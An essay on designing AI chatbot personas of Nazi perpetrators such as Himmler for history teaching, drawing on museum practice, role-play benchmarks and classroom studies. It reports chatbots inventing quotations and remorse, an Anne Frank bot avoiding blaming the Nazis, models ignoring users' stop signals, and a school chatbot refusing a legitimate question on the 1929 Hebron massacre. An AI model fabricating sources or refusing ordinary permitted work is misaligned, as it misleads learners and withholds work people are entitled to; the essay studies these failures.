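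The most direct evidence on showing flattering propaganda alongside photographs of atrocities is slightly worrying. Ditrich, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Vicious pictures?*, ran five experiments after a curator told them that people in his field regarded flattering images of Hitler as "vicious pictures". In one experiment, 172 people, mostly students, watched a slideshow. Everyone saw the same 16 atrocity photographs, but one group also saw 16 flattering propaganda pictures of Hitler, and that group felt less guilt and shame afterwards, according to Dolan (2026) in *New study shows how Nazi-era propaganda influences present-day attitudes*. The last and largest experiment, conducted online with about 640 Germans, did not reproduce the effect on guilt. When the researchers pooled all their data, the propaganda still reduced negative feelings and increased positive ones, but it had no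 effect on attitudes to Nazism.

Curators hope that a photograph of a corpse will undercut a smiling propaganda picture, but the propaganda may also make the corpse easier to look at. Ditrich and colleagues suspect that it distracts people. Ordinary snapshots from the period also made people happier, though they did less to relieve the bad feelings. The experiments don't show that Obersalzberg's method fails. No group saw the propaganda alone, so we can't tell how much the atrocity photographs weakened its effect. The pictures also appeared in random order, whereas a curator chooses two that belong together and explains why.

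The order in which visitors encounter material may matter as well. The IWM, a psychology institute in Tübingen that has worked with Obersalzberg since 2016, reports in *The visitors’ view on Obersalzberg* that hearing about Nazi crimes beforehand worsened people's mood, which affected how they rated related pictures. This modestly supports showing the crimes before material that makes the perpetrators look charming. The institute also built a touch table for the new exhibition, where visitors can take apart flattering, retouched portraits of Hitler by his photographer, Heinrich Hoffmann, instead of only looking at them (IWM 2023).

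### Surrounding Hitler's words with notes

Perpetrators' words are harder to handle than their portraits, because readers have to follow an argument before they can reject it. The best-known attempt to handle them is the critical edition of *Mein Kampf* that the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published in January 2016, just after the copyright expired. Historians at the institute, which also runs the exhibition at Obersalzberg, added more than 3,500 notes, which expanded the book from under 800 pages to nearly 2,000 in two large, plain volumes.

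The layout matters as much as the number of notes. Hitler's text sits on the right-hand page, with commentary on the facing page and around it, so even a reader who skips the notes sees that they are there. The notes trace where he got his ideas, correct his facts and describe what came of his proposals. For example, Hitler writes that he joined the party as member number seven, but his number was 555, on a list that began at 501 to make the party look bigger. A reader who learns this will probably trust the rest of his life story a little less.

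Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, opposed publication and compared the book to Pandora's box. The edition sold about 85,000 copies in its first year, far more than the institute had expected. The institute then said that fears of a boost for neo-Nazis had proved unfounded, citing reports from bookshops that buyers were mostly teachers and people interested in history. Those reports are somewhat reassuring about who bought the edition, but they don't show how the notes affected anyone's opinion of Hitler, and a neo-Nazi could already get an unannotated copy free online.

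Readers can use notes, but when a perpetrator's words are read aloud, another voice needs to interrupt them. DW reports that actors at the Topography of Terror once read from *The Kindly Ones*, Jonathan Littell's novel narrated by an SS officer, in a programme that also included letters and diaries by Holocaust victims. This put an invented perpetrator beside real victims. A persona of Himmler raises the same difficulty because its words are invented too, and its designer should at least make sure that the victims' words are authentic.

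### Speaking as a slave owner, or about one

Living-history sites, which employ costumed interpreters, have argued about this for decades. In *first-person interpretation*, an interpreter speaks as someone from the past, using "I" and pretending to know nothing of later events. In *third-person interpretation*, she may wear the same clothes but speaks as a modern person and calls the people of the past "they". At Plimoth Patuxets in Massachusetts, staff have traditionally played the English colonists in the first person, while the Indigenous staff at the nearby homesite speak as themselves.

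Museums have good reasons to present painful subjects in the third person, with interpreters speaking as themselves. An interpreter playing a slave owner can't tell visitors what happened to the people the owner sold, or admit that the owner's account of them is false. These roles are also hard on staff. An interpreter who plays an enslaved woman has to take insults and silly questions without answering as herself, and her colleague has to speak to her with contempt several times a day.

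Colonial Williamsburg, a restored eighteenth-century town in Virginia, tried the opposite in October 1994 by staging a slave auction. Christy Coleman, who ran its African American programmes, organised it and played one of the people for sale. Civil rights groups protested that it would turn a horror into entertainment. Before the sale, Coleman asked the crowd to watch first and judge afterwards. Jack Gravely of the NAACP, who had come to protest, changed his mind. "Pain had a face, indignity had a body, suffering had tears," he said. Other protesters did not change their minds, and Colonial Williamsburg never made the auction a regular event.

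In 1999 the town introduced a programme in which visitors could meet armed slave patrols. According to The Washington Post, one visitor attacked the actors playing the patrol, and another tried to lead the crowd in a revolt. The staff had to drop their roles to calm him down. These visitors had forgotten that the patrol were actors, which is a different failure from admiring a slave patrol. No label at the entrance would have prevented it, but the staff could deal with it because they were there.

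Some of these reasons for avoiding the first person also apply to AI personas. Concern for staff is a weaker reason, because software has no feelings for a rude visitor to hurt, as far as anyone knows. But the character's ignorance is just as much of a problem, and a student who belongs to the group the character despises may suffer much as an interpreter does.

### A wax Hitler to pose with

A museum in Yogyakarta, Indonesia, displayed a life-size figure of Hitler in front of a huge photograph of Auschwitz. The exhibit had no purpose beyond being looked at, and visitors took selfies with the figure, some giving the Nazi salute. A manager said at first that people were having fun. The museum removed the figure after Human Rights Watch and the Simon Wiesenthal Center objected in November 2017.

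The large, authentic photograph of Auschwitz right behind the figure of Hitler was a counter-image of a sort, but visitors used it as scenery. The museum had invited them to stand beside the figure, and that invitation influenced them more than the photograph did.

In 2008, Madame Tussauds in Berlin showed Hitler as a gloomy, defeated man at a desk in his bunker, and asked visitors not to photograph or pose with him. The desk also made it harder for visitors to put an arm around him. On the opening day, however, a man got past the guards and tore off the figure's head.

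Ridicule can also prevent reverence, though Levy's film suggests that laughter may make people slightly fonder of its target. The Obersalzberg Documentation Center has scheduled an exhibition of Achim Greser's Hitler cartoons for 26 November 2026 to 11 April 2027. Visitors will see the cartoons in the same building as extensive evidence of Nazi crimes, a context that a cinema doesn't provide.

### What visitors look at

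The House of the Wannsee Conference, a memorial in the Berlin villa where fifteen officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews in January 1942, tried to find out how much of its exhibition visitors read. In summer 2023, researchers discreetly followed 148 visitors through four of the later rooms of the exhibition, timed their stops and noted what they did. They also interviewed 111 visitors for five to ten minutes each.

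Visitors spent a total of about 11 minutes in the four rooms, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Visitor Research as a Component of Design for All*. The station about the conference participants attracted 121 of the 148 visitors, who stayed for 131 seconds on average. In the first room, 56% stopped at the general text explaining the context, but only 30 to 40% did in later rooms. The few who read it in the last room did so on their way out. A hands-on station for analysing photographs, somewhat like Obersalzberg's touch table, drew only 16 people, though they stayed for over a minute.

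Visitors go to the perpetrators first, and many never reach the context. Deborah Hartmann, who directs the memorial, told DW that concentrating on the fifteen men is tempting because it relieves everyone else of responsibility. Visitors seem to feel that temptation. But the researchers timed attention, and people could linger out of curiosity or horror, or because they are tired and waiting for a friend. The memorial warns that visitors had already been through four rooms and may have had enough, and that the observers could not always tell whether someone was looking at an object or its label.

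Visitors were more favourable in the interviews, and 98% found the texts easy or very easy to understand. Some thought the people and events were presented too soberly and wanted more emotion. Earlier research at the same house, by Pastor, Pinfold and Allinson (2020), in *Memory tourism*, found that meeting the perpetrator overwhelmed some visitors, while others lost interest in long and repetitive displays. Pastor's work on German memorial sites used visitor observations and exit interviews, which are useful for learning what people felt that day. Neither study measured whether anyone left with more sympathy for the perpetrators, or understood them better a month later.

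The Nation calls the plain, text-heavy German style a "book on a wall" and considers it outdated. If a designer copies that style into software, users will probably close the panel, even if it is respectable.

There is less evidence on how people connected with the victims would judge such software. *Can AI make Hitler cry?* (Rosenthal, 2025) compares how four generations of Holocaust descendants view AI-generated content about the Holocaust. The first and second generations cared most about emotional authenticity and were sceptical of AI, while the third and fourth trusted digital tools more. The youngest also learned about the Holocaust through short videos on TikTok and Instagram, which raised worries about trivializing it and turning trauma into a game. Rosenthal recommends combining AI with human storytelling and checks by scholars.

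The questions covered AI-generated Holocaust content generally, including tools for survivors' testimony, although the title suggests a study of Hitler personas. Someone could welcome an interactive recording of a survivor and still object strongly to a simulated Himmler. Trust in the content also doesn't show that it is good. If younger people are more willing to believe it, its mistakes will do more damage. Younger people also have more chances to encounter those mistakes. In a 2025 survey that Makhortykh describes in Politik & Kultur, 18.6% of American respondents and 12.7% of German ones said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust.

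### From the gallery to the chat window

Most of these techniques have a reasonable equivalent on a screen. The features below concern everything around the persona's words, because what it should say is a separate problem.

| In the museum | In a chat | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Small portraits, no relics | A small documentary photograph, with no cloned voice and no uniformed avatar | A user can copy the text into an app that adds a voice |
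| Crimes beside the idyll | When the user asks about an order, a record of its results opens beside the reply | On a phone there is hardly any "beside" |
| Victims' voices | Real letters and diaries, with the writer's name, at fixed points in the conversation | A user can scroll past what a visitor has to walk past |
| Notes around *Mein Kampf* | Sourced notes next to each reply, in type of the same size | Historians annotated a text that stays the same, but each reply is new |
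| A guide who says "they" | A separate historian's voice that the user can call and that can interrupt | A guide can see that a child is upset |
| No posing with the figure | No button for sharing a single line, and exports that include the notes | Anyone can take a screenshot |

The notes are the hardest to get right. The historians in Munich spent years annotating one book, whereas a program has to annotate each reply as soon as it is generated. If the same model writes both the reply and the correction, it may make the same mistake in both. It would be safer to have historians write notes in advance on the claims a perpetrator figure is likely to make, and have the software only choose among them. When no note fits, the interface should show that nobody has checked the reply.

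The Wannsee results also suggest where to put the context. An introductory page is like the general text at a museum's entrance, so a designer should assume that perhaps half of users will skip it. Notes that appear with the reply are more likely to be read, and a short explanation at the end may reach people who look for one as they leave. Researchers at the University of Sussex argue in REFRAME's *AI, Holocaust Distortion and Education* that AI should lead users to a diverse range of historical sources. A good test of the interface is whether users open any of them. Software can record this far more cheaply than a human observer can, provided users know about the recording.

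Someone also has to stay responsible after an exhibit opens. *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (Hardaker, 2026) sets out the view of Ailias, a company that makes AI historical figures, that each figure needs a named steward, continuing review by curators and openness about the choices behind it. Ailias has an interest in reassuring museums, but the advice is sensible. Späth's main criticism of Obersalzberg is that its catalogue never says outright that the far right still visits, though it shows a signpost to which strangers had added Hitler's vanished house after 2010. A persona's steward should know who is coming to admire it, and tell other users that some people do.

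A museum has three kinds of control that no feature in the table replaces. It controls the route, so nobody at Obersalzberg has to begin with Hitler's charm. It has some control over the company, because visitors are surrounded by strangers, guards and school groups, and most people won't salute a portrait in front of others. It also controls the pace, since the exhibition has an end and the building closes at night. A user alone with a persona can ask for the charm first and keep asking for it late into the night. Obersalzberg recommends its exhibition for people aged 12 and over and offers younger children their own tour, but a chat service often has only the user's word for her age.

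A designer can recover part of this by fixing the opening questions, limiting the length of a session or having students work in pairs. A museum that wants a persona could also keep it in the building, on one screen that visitors reach after the rooms about the victims, with a staff member nearby.

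## Writing what the simulated figure says

Small portraits and well-placed notes can limit the damage a simulated perpetrator does, but he still has to answer students' questions. If a simulated Himmler answers as the real man would have, the software is producing propaganda. Softening his answers usually excuses him, because the easiest way to make him milder is to have him express remorse.

Real perpetrators made excuses, so even a faithful persona can make them seem less guilty. In October 1943, Himmler boasted to SS generals about the murder of the Jews. In April 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he told Norbert Masur, a representative of the World Jewish Congress, that the camps had needed crematoria because of epidemics. A faithful Himmler is therefore proud or evasive depending on the date and the listener. The designer should pick a date, keep the persona to it, and tell students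 what it is.

### How personas drift into apology

The Historical Figures app simulated several repentant Nazis besides Himmler. The Daily Wire reports that the app's Reinhard Heydrich, the SS general who chaired the Wannsee Conference, called the Holocaust a tragedy. Most of the Jews murdered in the Holocaust were still alive when the real Heydrich died in June 1942, so the app had him regret events he mostly didn't live to see.

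Personas of victims drift the same way. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried an Anne Frank chatbot from SchoolAI, a Utah company that sells chatbots to schools. The chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis for her death, according to Wilkins's *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*. "Instead of focusing on blame," it suggested learning from the past and asked how history could help build a more tolerant world. Schönemann called the chatbot "a kind of grave-robbing" and said it broke every premise of Holocaust education. A simulated Anne Frank who won't blame anyone excuses the Nazis at least as effectively as a remorseful Himmler does, because her reply sounds like a victim's forgiveness.

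SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that staff had told the persona to keep replies short, stay in character and stick to the theme of the lesson, so questions such as "Who killed you?" got partial answers. In the company's example, the character replied that she had died of illness in a concentration camp and then turned to building a better future. The instructions explain why the reply was short, but not why it mentioned a better future and left out the Nazis.

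The same thing can happen when no one asks for a persona. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches with the wartime diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko S. In an entry about the 1944 Battle of Saipan, she hopes to be no weaker than the Japanese women who killed themselves on the island. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what Setsuko had written. The diary isn't online, and DeepSeek answered that it knew of no such record. ChatGPT invented quotations. Gemini placed her on Saipan, where she had never been, and described a change from pride to "profound disillusionment". It made the familiar error of replacing a fervent teenager with one whose doubts a modern reader would share. One question per chatbot can't show which is most reliable.

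### Where the drift comes from

The last stage of training a language model is usually *preference training*. People or other models compare possible replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Those replies tend to be kind and helpful, so the model learns that someone asked about a terrible act should acknowledge the harm and look ahead. It can carry that habit into a role and make Himmler sound sorry, even if no one told it that he was.

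*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the same open model before and after preference training. Each version played scenes with three characters and was scored on how faithful it was to the characters' profiles. In scenes with mostly immoral characters, the score fell from 13.4 to 7.0 after the training. In the other scenes, it rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. The quality of the stories improved in both groups. This is awkward for a school, because good writing makes an unfaithful portrayal harder to spot.

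That comparison covers only one model, but immoral characters also scored lower than moral ones in all five models that Jun and colleagues tested. This was largely true regardless of whether the model already knew the character or how the designer formatted the profile. Scores dropped most on characters' goals and moral views, and held up fairly well on traits such as extraversion. A Himmler persona might therefore capture his fussiness but fail to convey the reasons for his actions, which the student wants to understand.

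Models may also leave out malice unless the prompt suggests it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. When people explained his behaviour in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on what he did, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of answers from Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model. When the researchers added a sentence giving him a grudge, 55% to 93% of the model's answers mentioned such a motive.

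Wu and Shi also measured the model's internal activity while it rated the motives of a doctor in a similar story. The ratings did not seem to conceal a suspicion of malice, since the internal activity showed little of it. However, the ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the internal activity indicated. Judging a whistleblower is very different from playing Himmler, and nobody knows the true motives of a character in a story. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution, which is to write the perpetrator's documented motives into the persona's instructions instead of leaving the model to supply them.

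Sand instead blames the tendency of chatbots to repeat whatever is most common in their sources. This could affect a simulated Himmler too. Most of what people have written about him since 1945 condemns him, and a model that puts this material into the first person may easily produce a man who condemns himself. If so, training models to be less agreeable would solve only part of the problem.

### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

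A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The best-known one for playing villains is Moral RolePlay, from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). It uses 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character's listed traits.

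| Moral level | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|
| 1. Virtuous, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but well-meaning | 3.14 |
| 3. Self-serving | 2.71 |
| 4. Malicious, such as King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, is between well-meaning characters and selfish ones. The drop from selfish to malicious is only another 0.09. This is a problem for history teachers, because an official who signs deportation lists to get promoted is closer to the selfish characters of the third level than to a malicious one like Joffrey, a sadistic boy king.

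Yi and colleagues calculated each score with this formula:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

The judge gives every inconsistency a deduction from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). D is the sum of the deductions, and Dm is the largest single one, which counts again so that a serious lapse lowers the score more. T is the number of times the character speaks, and it adds a small bonus because a longer performance has more opportunities to go wrong.

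Suppose a villain speaks four times and makes two slips, one costing 3 points and the other 1. Then D = 4, Dm = 3 and T = 4, so the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3. If he speaks four more times without a slip, it rises to 3.9. The higher score is reasonable for a fantasy king, but an invented apology from Himmler is no less false if he stays in character afterwards. The gap of 0.59 between heroes and villains in the table equals little more than one extra point of deductions per character, so the models were noticeably worse at playing villains but not hopeless.

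The models portrayed deceit less well than cruelty. Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters lost the most points, about 3.5 each on average, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. In a scene where two scheming monarchs try to outwit each other, GLM-4.6, the model that scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The real Himmler could discuss mass murder like an administrator, so a simulated Himmler who shouted would be easy to hate but would teach a class to look out for the wrong behavior.

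Letting models reason before they answered barely changed the villains' scores (2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without). Rewording the prompt from "you are playing the role of" the character to "you are" the character also made little difference.

Yi and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that safety training causes the weakness. Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked in the lower half for villains, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places. Models also lost more points on loyal heroes (3.43) than on cruel villains, and no company trains its models to avoid loyalty. Jun and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is better evidence that training is at least part of the cause.

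### What newer models do

Nobody seems to have repeated Moral RolePlay with the models of late 2026, but related tests suggest that these models have improved unevenly. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. The researchers interviewed the characters along the way. The answers averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for matching the characters' profiles and did not get worse as the stories went on.

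The characters' actions were more cautious than their answers. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. One character, Isolde, told every interviewer that her own supremacy came before any moral restraint, then backed down when her profile called for force. She was not typical, though. When a profile called for violence, threats, theft or deception, five of the models followed through about 80% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 64% of the time. So current models will usually play people who do wrong. But a persona can describe its beliefs perfectly and still fail to act on them, so a designer should ask a simulated Himmler about particular orders as well as his opinions.

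Perpetrators also include clerks and policemen. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how models play people with ordinary jobs, using almost 24,000 dilemmas in which the role's values conflict with general morality. A trade compliance officer, for instance, might have to decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment. Twelve of the 17 models chose general morality more often than the role's values. Newer versions weren't necessarily more faithful to the role. GPT-4.1 sided with the role 59% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 25%, while DeepSeek's figure fell from 51% for V3 to 23% for V3.2. Some of these choices may have been in character, since plenty of compliance officers would report the problem. But a simulated railway clerk who refuses to schedule the deportation trains would badly mislead a class about how many real clerks refused.

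Models can also fail in opposite ways under the same instructions. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play a menacing game character who must stay in role but respect a player's signal to stop or ease off. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the role in 73% of conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B stayed in role but ignored the player's signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, respectively. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke failures, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. A school needs a model playing Himmler to stay in role when a student asks a hard question and drop the role when she is upset, and it can't assume that a model that does one will do the other.

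### A good performance can be bad history

A judge with a good profile can tell whether a model has played a fictional character well, because the character is whatever the author made him. Himmler was a real person, so a portrayal of him also has to match the historical record. If the profile lists him as cruel, arrogant and fanatical, an invented rant will score well, and a calm speech about decency may lose points even though he really gave one. The profile also won't help the judge notice a wrong date, a meeting that never took place or an order that someone else signed.

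Historical accuracy is also harder to define when the figure lied. A simulated Himmler who blames epidemics for the crematoria is repeating a false claim that the real Himmler made. The designer needs to check separately whether Himmler made a claim and whether it was true. The character's words should pass the first check, and something outside the character has to correct any that fail the second.

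### Tying answers to documents

The most direct way to prevent invented remorse is to restrict the persona to claims that a document supports. Humy.ai advertises roughly this with its linked quotations, and *Social Studies AI Platform for K-12 Teachers* adds that the company publishes its own error rate. These are the seller's own claims, but a teacher can check them fairly quickly by asking a figure ten awkward questions and opening every link.

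The software should record and show who said each quoted passage, when and to whom, because a link to a genuine document doesn't guarantee that the words are the figure's own. Gemini told Sand that Setsuko's diary began with "Now begins our cave life", which is a real line from the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier. The audience matters a great deal with Himmler, who spoke differently to SS generals than to a representative of the World Jewish Congress.

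The sentences between the quotations are also a risk, because the model's own habits can return when it summarises a document instead of quoting it. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a press release about a Cornell historian's test, reports that AI "essentially ignores" how much survivors suffered emotionally. The historian thinks AI systems write coherently but handle contradiction badly. Himmler's statements contradict each other, and a summary that reconciles them would remove the contradictions a student could question him about. It is safer to quote him briefly and keep the linking text dull.

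Often no document will answer the question. A prompt printed in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), for a role-play set in Vienna in 1936, instructs the model to stay as close as possible to the facts and to keep to "historical plausibility" when it has to go beyond them. That is sensible for details of a street scene, such as the weather. It is much riskier for a perpetrator's conscience, because a model asked for a plausible answer tends to produce regret, and many users find regret plausible too. On questions about what Himmler felt or intended, the software should report that it knows of no record, as DeepSeek did with Setsuko's diary.

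Some developers have instead trained models on invented memories. For *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) had a language model expand short biographies, usually from Wikipedia, into scenes with dialogue and private thoughts. Julius Caesar's biography became about 1,600 scenes and 820,000 words. They also added scenes in which characters failed to understand modern topics such as computer programming, a useful way to stop a persona from knowing the future. But most of the thoughts and feelings of a Himmler trained this way would be invented by a model that may already tend to make him remorseful, and students couldn't trace his statements back to a source. Jan Betley and colleagues also reported in 2025 that training a model on a perpetrator's biography can change its behaviour far outside the role.

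### A narrator who interrupts

Documents can stop the software from inventing excuses for Himmler, but the persona can still repeat excuses he really made. A narrator with a separate voice and a different place on the screen has to correct them. If the designer instead tells the persona to be historically responsible and correct its own lies, it will portray a man who confesses to lying, which is again invented remorse.

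SchoolAI adopted a version of this after its Anne Frank character was criticized. In the company's example of an improved reply, the character names Bergen-Belsen and explains that her family was deported after more than two years in hiding. A note outside her voice then identifies the Nazi regime as responsible for the Holocaust. This reply is clearly better than the old one, but the character goes on to speak of her belief in "the goodness of people" and of a future of understanding and peace. The note supplied the missing fact without correcting the drift in her own words. The company also chose the example itself, and one example doesn't show how often other replies improved.

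A narrator has more to do in a simulation of a perpetrator than in one of Anne Frank. It should interrupt when the character states a falsehood, uses a euphemism such as "evacuation" for murder, or talks about an order without mentioning the people it killed. It should also take over when a question has no documented answer or is about something after the character's date. The character's turns need to be short, perhaps two or three sentences, because a correction after a page of fluent argument comes too late.

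If the narrator interrupts, a student who wants to catch Himmler out herself may lose the chance. When she has the documents, the narrator could wait for one follow-up question before stepping in, as long as it always steps in before she leaves the topic. It should correct falsehoods about the victims immediately.

A second character can't replace the narrator. Humy.ai advertises panels of up to ten figures in one chat. If a simulated survivor answered Himmler in such a panel, the user would have to rely on one set of generated words to correct another, and the simulation would attribute invented testimony to a victim.

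### Refusing some subjects

Refusal is the easiest remedy to build, but also the easiest to overdo. According to All Israel News' *‘Progressive indoctrination’ via AI*, an Israeli teacher asked a school chatbot about the 1929 Hebron massacre, in which Arab rioters killed Jews. The chatbot refused to answer and told the teacher to get mental health help. The complaint came from a coalition of campaigning organisations, some of them conservative, so the incident may not show how the chatbot usually behaved. Still, a filter that reacts to words such as "massacre" will block history lessons as well as abuse.

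A Himmler persona that won't discuss the murder of the Jews is worse than no persona, because it can still chat about farming and his career. Whether it refuses should depend on what the user wants it to do, not on the topic. It can answer a question about why Himmler thought the killing was right, with a quotation and an interruption. It shouldn't write a new speech to win the user over, comment on present-day politics or minorities, or tell jokes about the camps. The rule about sources already excludes most of these, because no document can support them.

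The narrator should deliver the refusal, give the reason in a sentence and suggest something to read. If the simulated Himmler declines to say anything hateful, he seems more decent than the real one was. The simulated Goebbels gave Motherboard's reporter an error message, which teaches nothing.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a student asks a Himmler persona, set in October 1943, whether he is responsible for the murder of the Jews.

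A remorseful persona tells her that terrible things happened, that events went further than he intended, and that he hopes her generation will choose tolerance. The remorse is invented, as it was in the Historical Figures app, and this version is the worst history of the three. A teacher who is only looking for hate speech is also likely to miss the problem, because every sentence sounds decent.

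A propagandistic persona proudly accepts responsibility and then argues at length that the Jews were a threat. This is much closer to Himmler's real attitude, and a judge like the one in Moral RolePlay might give it a high score. But the model would be composing new arguments for genocide, probably better written than Himmler's own, and leaving a teenager to answer them by herself. That risks normalization even if Himmler held every opinion expressed.

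In the sourced and interrupted version, the simulated Himmler says yes and quotes one of Himmler's own speeches. On 6 October 1943, two days after addressing the SS generals, Himmler told Nazi party leaders at Posen that they had taken on "the responsibility for a deed, not only for an idea". The reply gives the date and audience and links to the speech.

Then the narrator steps in, because even this honest quotation flatters Himmler, who was presenting himself as a man carrying a heavy burden for his people. The narrator points out that in the same sentence Himmler spoke of taking the secret to the grave. The narrator also shows what the responsibility meant in practice. Less than a month later, on 3 and 4 November, SS men and police carried out Himmler's order to kill the Jews still in labour camps in the Lublin district, and shot about 42,000 people. The narrator then asks the student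 what Himmler can have meant by responsibility if he never intended to answer to anyone for it.

She might reply that Himmler was only following Hitler's orders. The character can quote Himmler's July 1942 letter to the SS general Gottlob Berger, in which he wrote that Hitler had laid this order on his shoulders and that nobody could take the responsibility from him. So Himmler claimed to be acting on an order but rejected the excuse people often make of it. If she asks whether he is sorry, the character stays silent and the narrator tells her that no reliable record shows he ever was.

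This is the best of the three answers, though it is slower and less entertaining, and somebody has to find the documents and write the notes. It resembles a source packet, except that the student chooses the questions and can follow up on an evasion. If she only clicks through the quotations in order, a packet would work as well and be cheaper.

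## Testing a persona with learners before release

The Himmler persona with sources and narrator interruptions seems like the best design, but a historian can't tell from a transcript what a seventeen-year-old will take from it. The student may skip the narrator's notes and remember only that Himmler spoke of bearing a heavy responsibility. To find out, someone has to let students use the persona and then measure separately how well they understand Himmler and how they feel about him.

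### Four possible results

The fairest comparison is between students who used the persona and similar students who spent the same time on a source packet. Comparing students' ratings before and after the lesson can mislead, especially if the perpetrator is not well known. A student who has never heard of Göring may place him in the middle of a feeling thermometer, then lower her rating once she learns who he was, even if the persona charmed her.

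The persona works if students come to understand the figure better and feel less warmth toward him. But students who already rate their warmth toward Himmler at 0 or 1 out of 10 can hardly go lower, so for them, better understanding with no change in warmth is enough.

If both rise, the important question is whether students also blame Himmler less. A student who now thinks he couldn't help what he did has learned to excuse him, even if she can explain his career well.

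If learners feel warmer toward the figure but understand the figure less after using the persona, it has failed outright. The apologetic Nazis in the Historical Figures app could plausibly have this effect, because their invented regret makes them seem nicer and replaces their reasons for what they did.

If students come away hating Himmler more but able to explain less, they are no better prepared to recognise his reasoning in someone who seems normal. Anyone who checks only for admiration will miss this and call the persona safe.

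### Why engagement counts as neither

Developers often report that students enjoyed a persona or spent a long time with it, but neither shows that students learned more. In *Mirroring the Past* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 36 adults in Shenzhen watched two AI-generated videos about a local culture from over 3,000 years ago. The narrator had the viewer's own face and voice in one video and was a stranger in the other. Viewers were more absorbed when the narrator looked and sounded like them (5.17 against 4.67 on a transportation scale) and felt closer to the ancient people, but they scored lower on a quiz about the content (56.44 against 63.50). "I remember the visuals, but I don't remember what it actually talked about," one said. A narrator with the viewer's own face is an unusual distraction, so a Himmler persona might not lower scores in the same way.

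In a much larger trial, reported in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) randomly assigned chatbots to 2,440 secondary students. Offering a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised engagement, measured as the share of modules completed, by 9.7 percentage points, but raised test scores by only 0.06 standard deviations. At that size, the average student offered the chatbot would score higher than about 52% of those who weren't. The researchers think engagement was the main route to learning, so it is worth having, but it can't replace a test of what students learned.

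Engagement is also ambiguous when the persona is a perpetrator. A student who is still talking to a simulated Himmler an hour after the lesson may be curious about the history or may admire him, and the time log would look the same in either case.

### What studies of historical chatbots have measured

Most research on AI in history teaching can't show whether personas teach well. The review *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in History Education* found 18 empirical studies, most of which were qualitative or used mixed methods.

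A project at Lingnan University in Hong Kong, described in The Digital Orientalist's *Voices from the Past* (2025), may be the closest to a test of a perpetrator persona with learners. Undergraduate and graduate students questioned simulated Chinese figures, including Mao Zedong, whose policies led to a famine that killed tens of millions. The software based its answers on the figures' own writings and other historical documents. The evidence on learning came from students' reflection assignments. These can show what students noticed, but a student writing for a teacher is unlikely to admit that the simulated Mao won her over.

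In *Caesar Speaks Again*, Uzor tested an app that lets museum visitors talk to historical avatars on their phones, and studied engagement, trust, historical accuracy and how people interacted with the AI. None of these projects seems to have measured whether users felt warmer towards the figure afterwards, which is a serious gap when the figure is Mao or Caesar.

Some educators would rather not run such lessons at all. Amy Allen and David Hicks, who research history education at Virginia Tech, tell teachers "please don't" in Civics of Technology's *From Technocuriosity to Chatty Geeps*. They describe an Anne Frank persona on Character.AI that stated the Holocaust's death toll and named J. K. Rowling as a literary inspiration. They suggest treating a transcript of such a chat as evidence of how people remember Anne Frank today. A large trial could add a fourth lesson in which the class analyzes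 a finished transcript and nobody talks to the persona.

### Measuring understanding

Historical perspective-taking is hard to test in a whole class, because interviews take a long time and quizzes mostly test factual knowledge. Hartmann and Hasselhorn (2008) devised a 15-minute test in *Historical Perspective Taking*. Students read about Hannes, a 20-year-old in Düsseldorf in 1930 whose father's shoe business is close to collapse. He tells a friend that Germany needs a ruler who really takes the lead. Students then rate nine statements about whether he could vote for an anti-democratic party like the Nazis, from 0 (doesn't fit his situation at all) to 3 (fits it very well).

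Three of the statements rely on hindsight, such as "It is evident that this will lead to war." Three place Hannes in his own time, such as "To him, Hitler probably represents a strong leader." The other three predict his vote from his social role, for example as a businessman's son. A student who is good at perspective-taking should reject the first three and accept the second three.

Among 170 German pupils aged about 16, all from the top school track, roughly a quarter did this clearly. Another 66% leaned the same way, and 10% leaned towards hindsight. The strongest group had better history grades than the others, but the middle group's grades were no better than the weakest group's.

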